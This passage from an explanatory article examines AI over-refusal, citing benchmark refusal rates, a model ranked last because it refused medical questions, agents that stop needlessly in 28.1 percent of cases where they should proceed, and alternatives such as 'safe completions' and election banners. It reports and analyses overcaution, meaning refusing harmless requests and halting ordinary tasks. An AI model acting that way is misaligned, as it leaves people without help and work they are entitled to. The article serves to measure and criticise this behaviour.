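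The reason for the change is unclear. When the researchers asked Google's AI, its answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize. This is poor evidence of Google's motives, because a language model usually has no access to inside information about company decisions.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023), an influential early test, called it "exaggerated safety" and found it in several leading models. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 explained how, while another replied that the question was not meaningful. The researchers concluded that models had become too sensitive to particular words. A blocklist makes the same mistake when it suppresses "To Kill a Mockingbird" because it contains "kill", but the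 models had learned the mistake in training.

Recent results vary widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested ten models from late 2025 and early 2026 on questions in several fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) used prompts about biological research, some of them classed as benign, and *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) asked about laboratory procedures. *GlobeBench* (2026) had models simulate how an environment responds to events.

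| Test | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| *Response drift* | Ten models together | 0.28% |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models | 0% |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% |
| *RefusalBench*, benign prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
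| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% |

These figures don't all measure over-refusal. Most refusals in *Response drift* were responses to questions about safety, and some of those refusals may have been right. The *GlobeBench* figures don't separate harmless items from harmful ones. The benign part of *RefusalBench* had only 12 prompts, which the researchers gave to each model five times.

No single number describes how cautious a model is, because its refusal rate can vary widely with the task. Claude Opus 5 refused none of the 1,490 attempts at laboratory questions but nearly two thirds of the simulation items. Wording can matter just as much as the task. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent of the full set of *RefusalBench* prompts in the standard version and 86.7 percent when the researchers framed the same requests differently.

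All 3,696 refusals by AI companies' systems on *GlobeBench* came from the four Claude models. The newer Claude models refused less than the ones they replaced, so over-refusal may be falling. But a 41 percent refusal rate is still far above the rates of the other 16 models.

Refusals can hide how capable a model is. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Fable 5 with three other models on eight sets of questions. On every set where it refused an appreciable share, Fable 5 ranked last if refusals counted as wrong answers and first if only the questions it answered counted. It missed 258 questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but all three other models answered 215 of those correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain most of its misses.

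If an answer might help someone make a biological weapon, the harm would be so severe that the rule's threshold is well below 1 percent. That could justify some of the model's caution, but only when it can't tell a dangerous question from an ordinary one. The three other models, two of them also made by Anthropic, refused no more than 0.4 percent of the written medical questions, which suggests that most were easy to recognise as harmless.

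For AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, stopping before an action is the equivalent of a refusal. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), agents stopped in 28.1 percent of cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0 percent of cases where they should have stopped. Going ahead was right in 52.8 percent of all cases, so 1,000 decisions would include about 148 needless stops and 5 wrong actions. At those rates, the two kinds of mistake do equal harm in total only if a wrong action is about 30 times as harmful as a needless stop. That may well be true of deleting a company's records, but it isn't true of sending a routine reminder. *SteerBench-Work* includes many scenarios chosen to provoke needless stops, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

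### What can a model do besides refuse?

A search engine can show or hide a suggestion but has little room to explain it, whereas a language model can write a different answer. Suppose someone asks whether the mayor of Millbrook was convicted of fraud, and a direct answer has a 40 percent chance of defaming her. If the harm H is 100 and the value V is 50, answering is worth −10 on average, so refusing, at zero, is better. But the model could instead report what it found in court records and news articles and say what those sources don't establish. If that reply is worth 30 when it does no harm, and has a 5 percent chance of doing the same harm, its average value is 23.5, which is higher than that of either answering directly or refusing.

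OpenAI built this idea into training with GPT-5 in August 2025, calling it "safe completions". Earlier safety training had mostly taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The newer method scores the answer itself for safety and helpfulness, so a model can be rewarded for explaining a risk in general terms while leaving out the dangerous details. This helps most with questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The method still depends on the model recognising which details are dangerous.

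When a user asks a loaded question, such as why old people are so stubborn, a model can explain that this is a common generalisation, describe what research has found about personality and age, and point out how much individuals differ. A refusal does nothing to correct the user's belief, and may imply that the truth is too awkward to mention. But in answering, the model may repeat the stereotype to someone who hadn't meant it seriously, or lecture a person who only wanted help with a stubborn father. A short correction followed by practical advice would usually serve both.

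On elections, companies can direct people to an official source whether or not the model answers. Anthropic shows a banner beside Claude's replies that sends American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. States United recommends such banners because they don't depend on the model getting every fact right. In September 2026, Google announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) that it was adding polling places, registration deadlines and other official data to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. A deadline copied from a state's own records is much less likely to be wrong than one a model produces from its training data, so the company has less reason to make the model decline to answer.

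Political questions without an official answer are harder. Anthropic wants Claude to give "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" to them (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. If every error did harm, the cost rule would favour refusing when the harm from an error is more than about 1.8 times the benefit of a good answer. Many errors are trivial, such as a wrong date for an old speech, but a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting.
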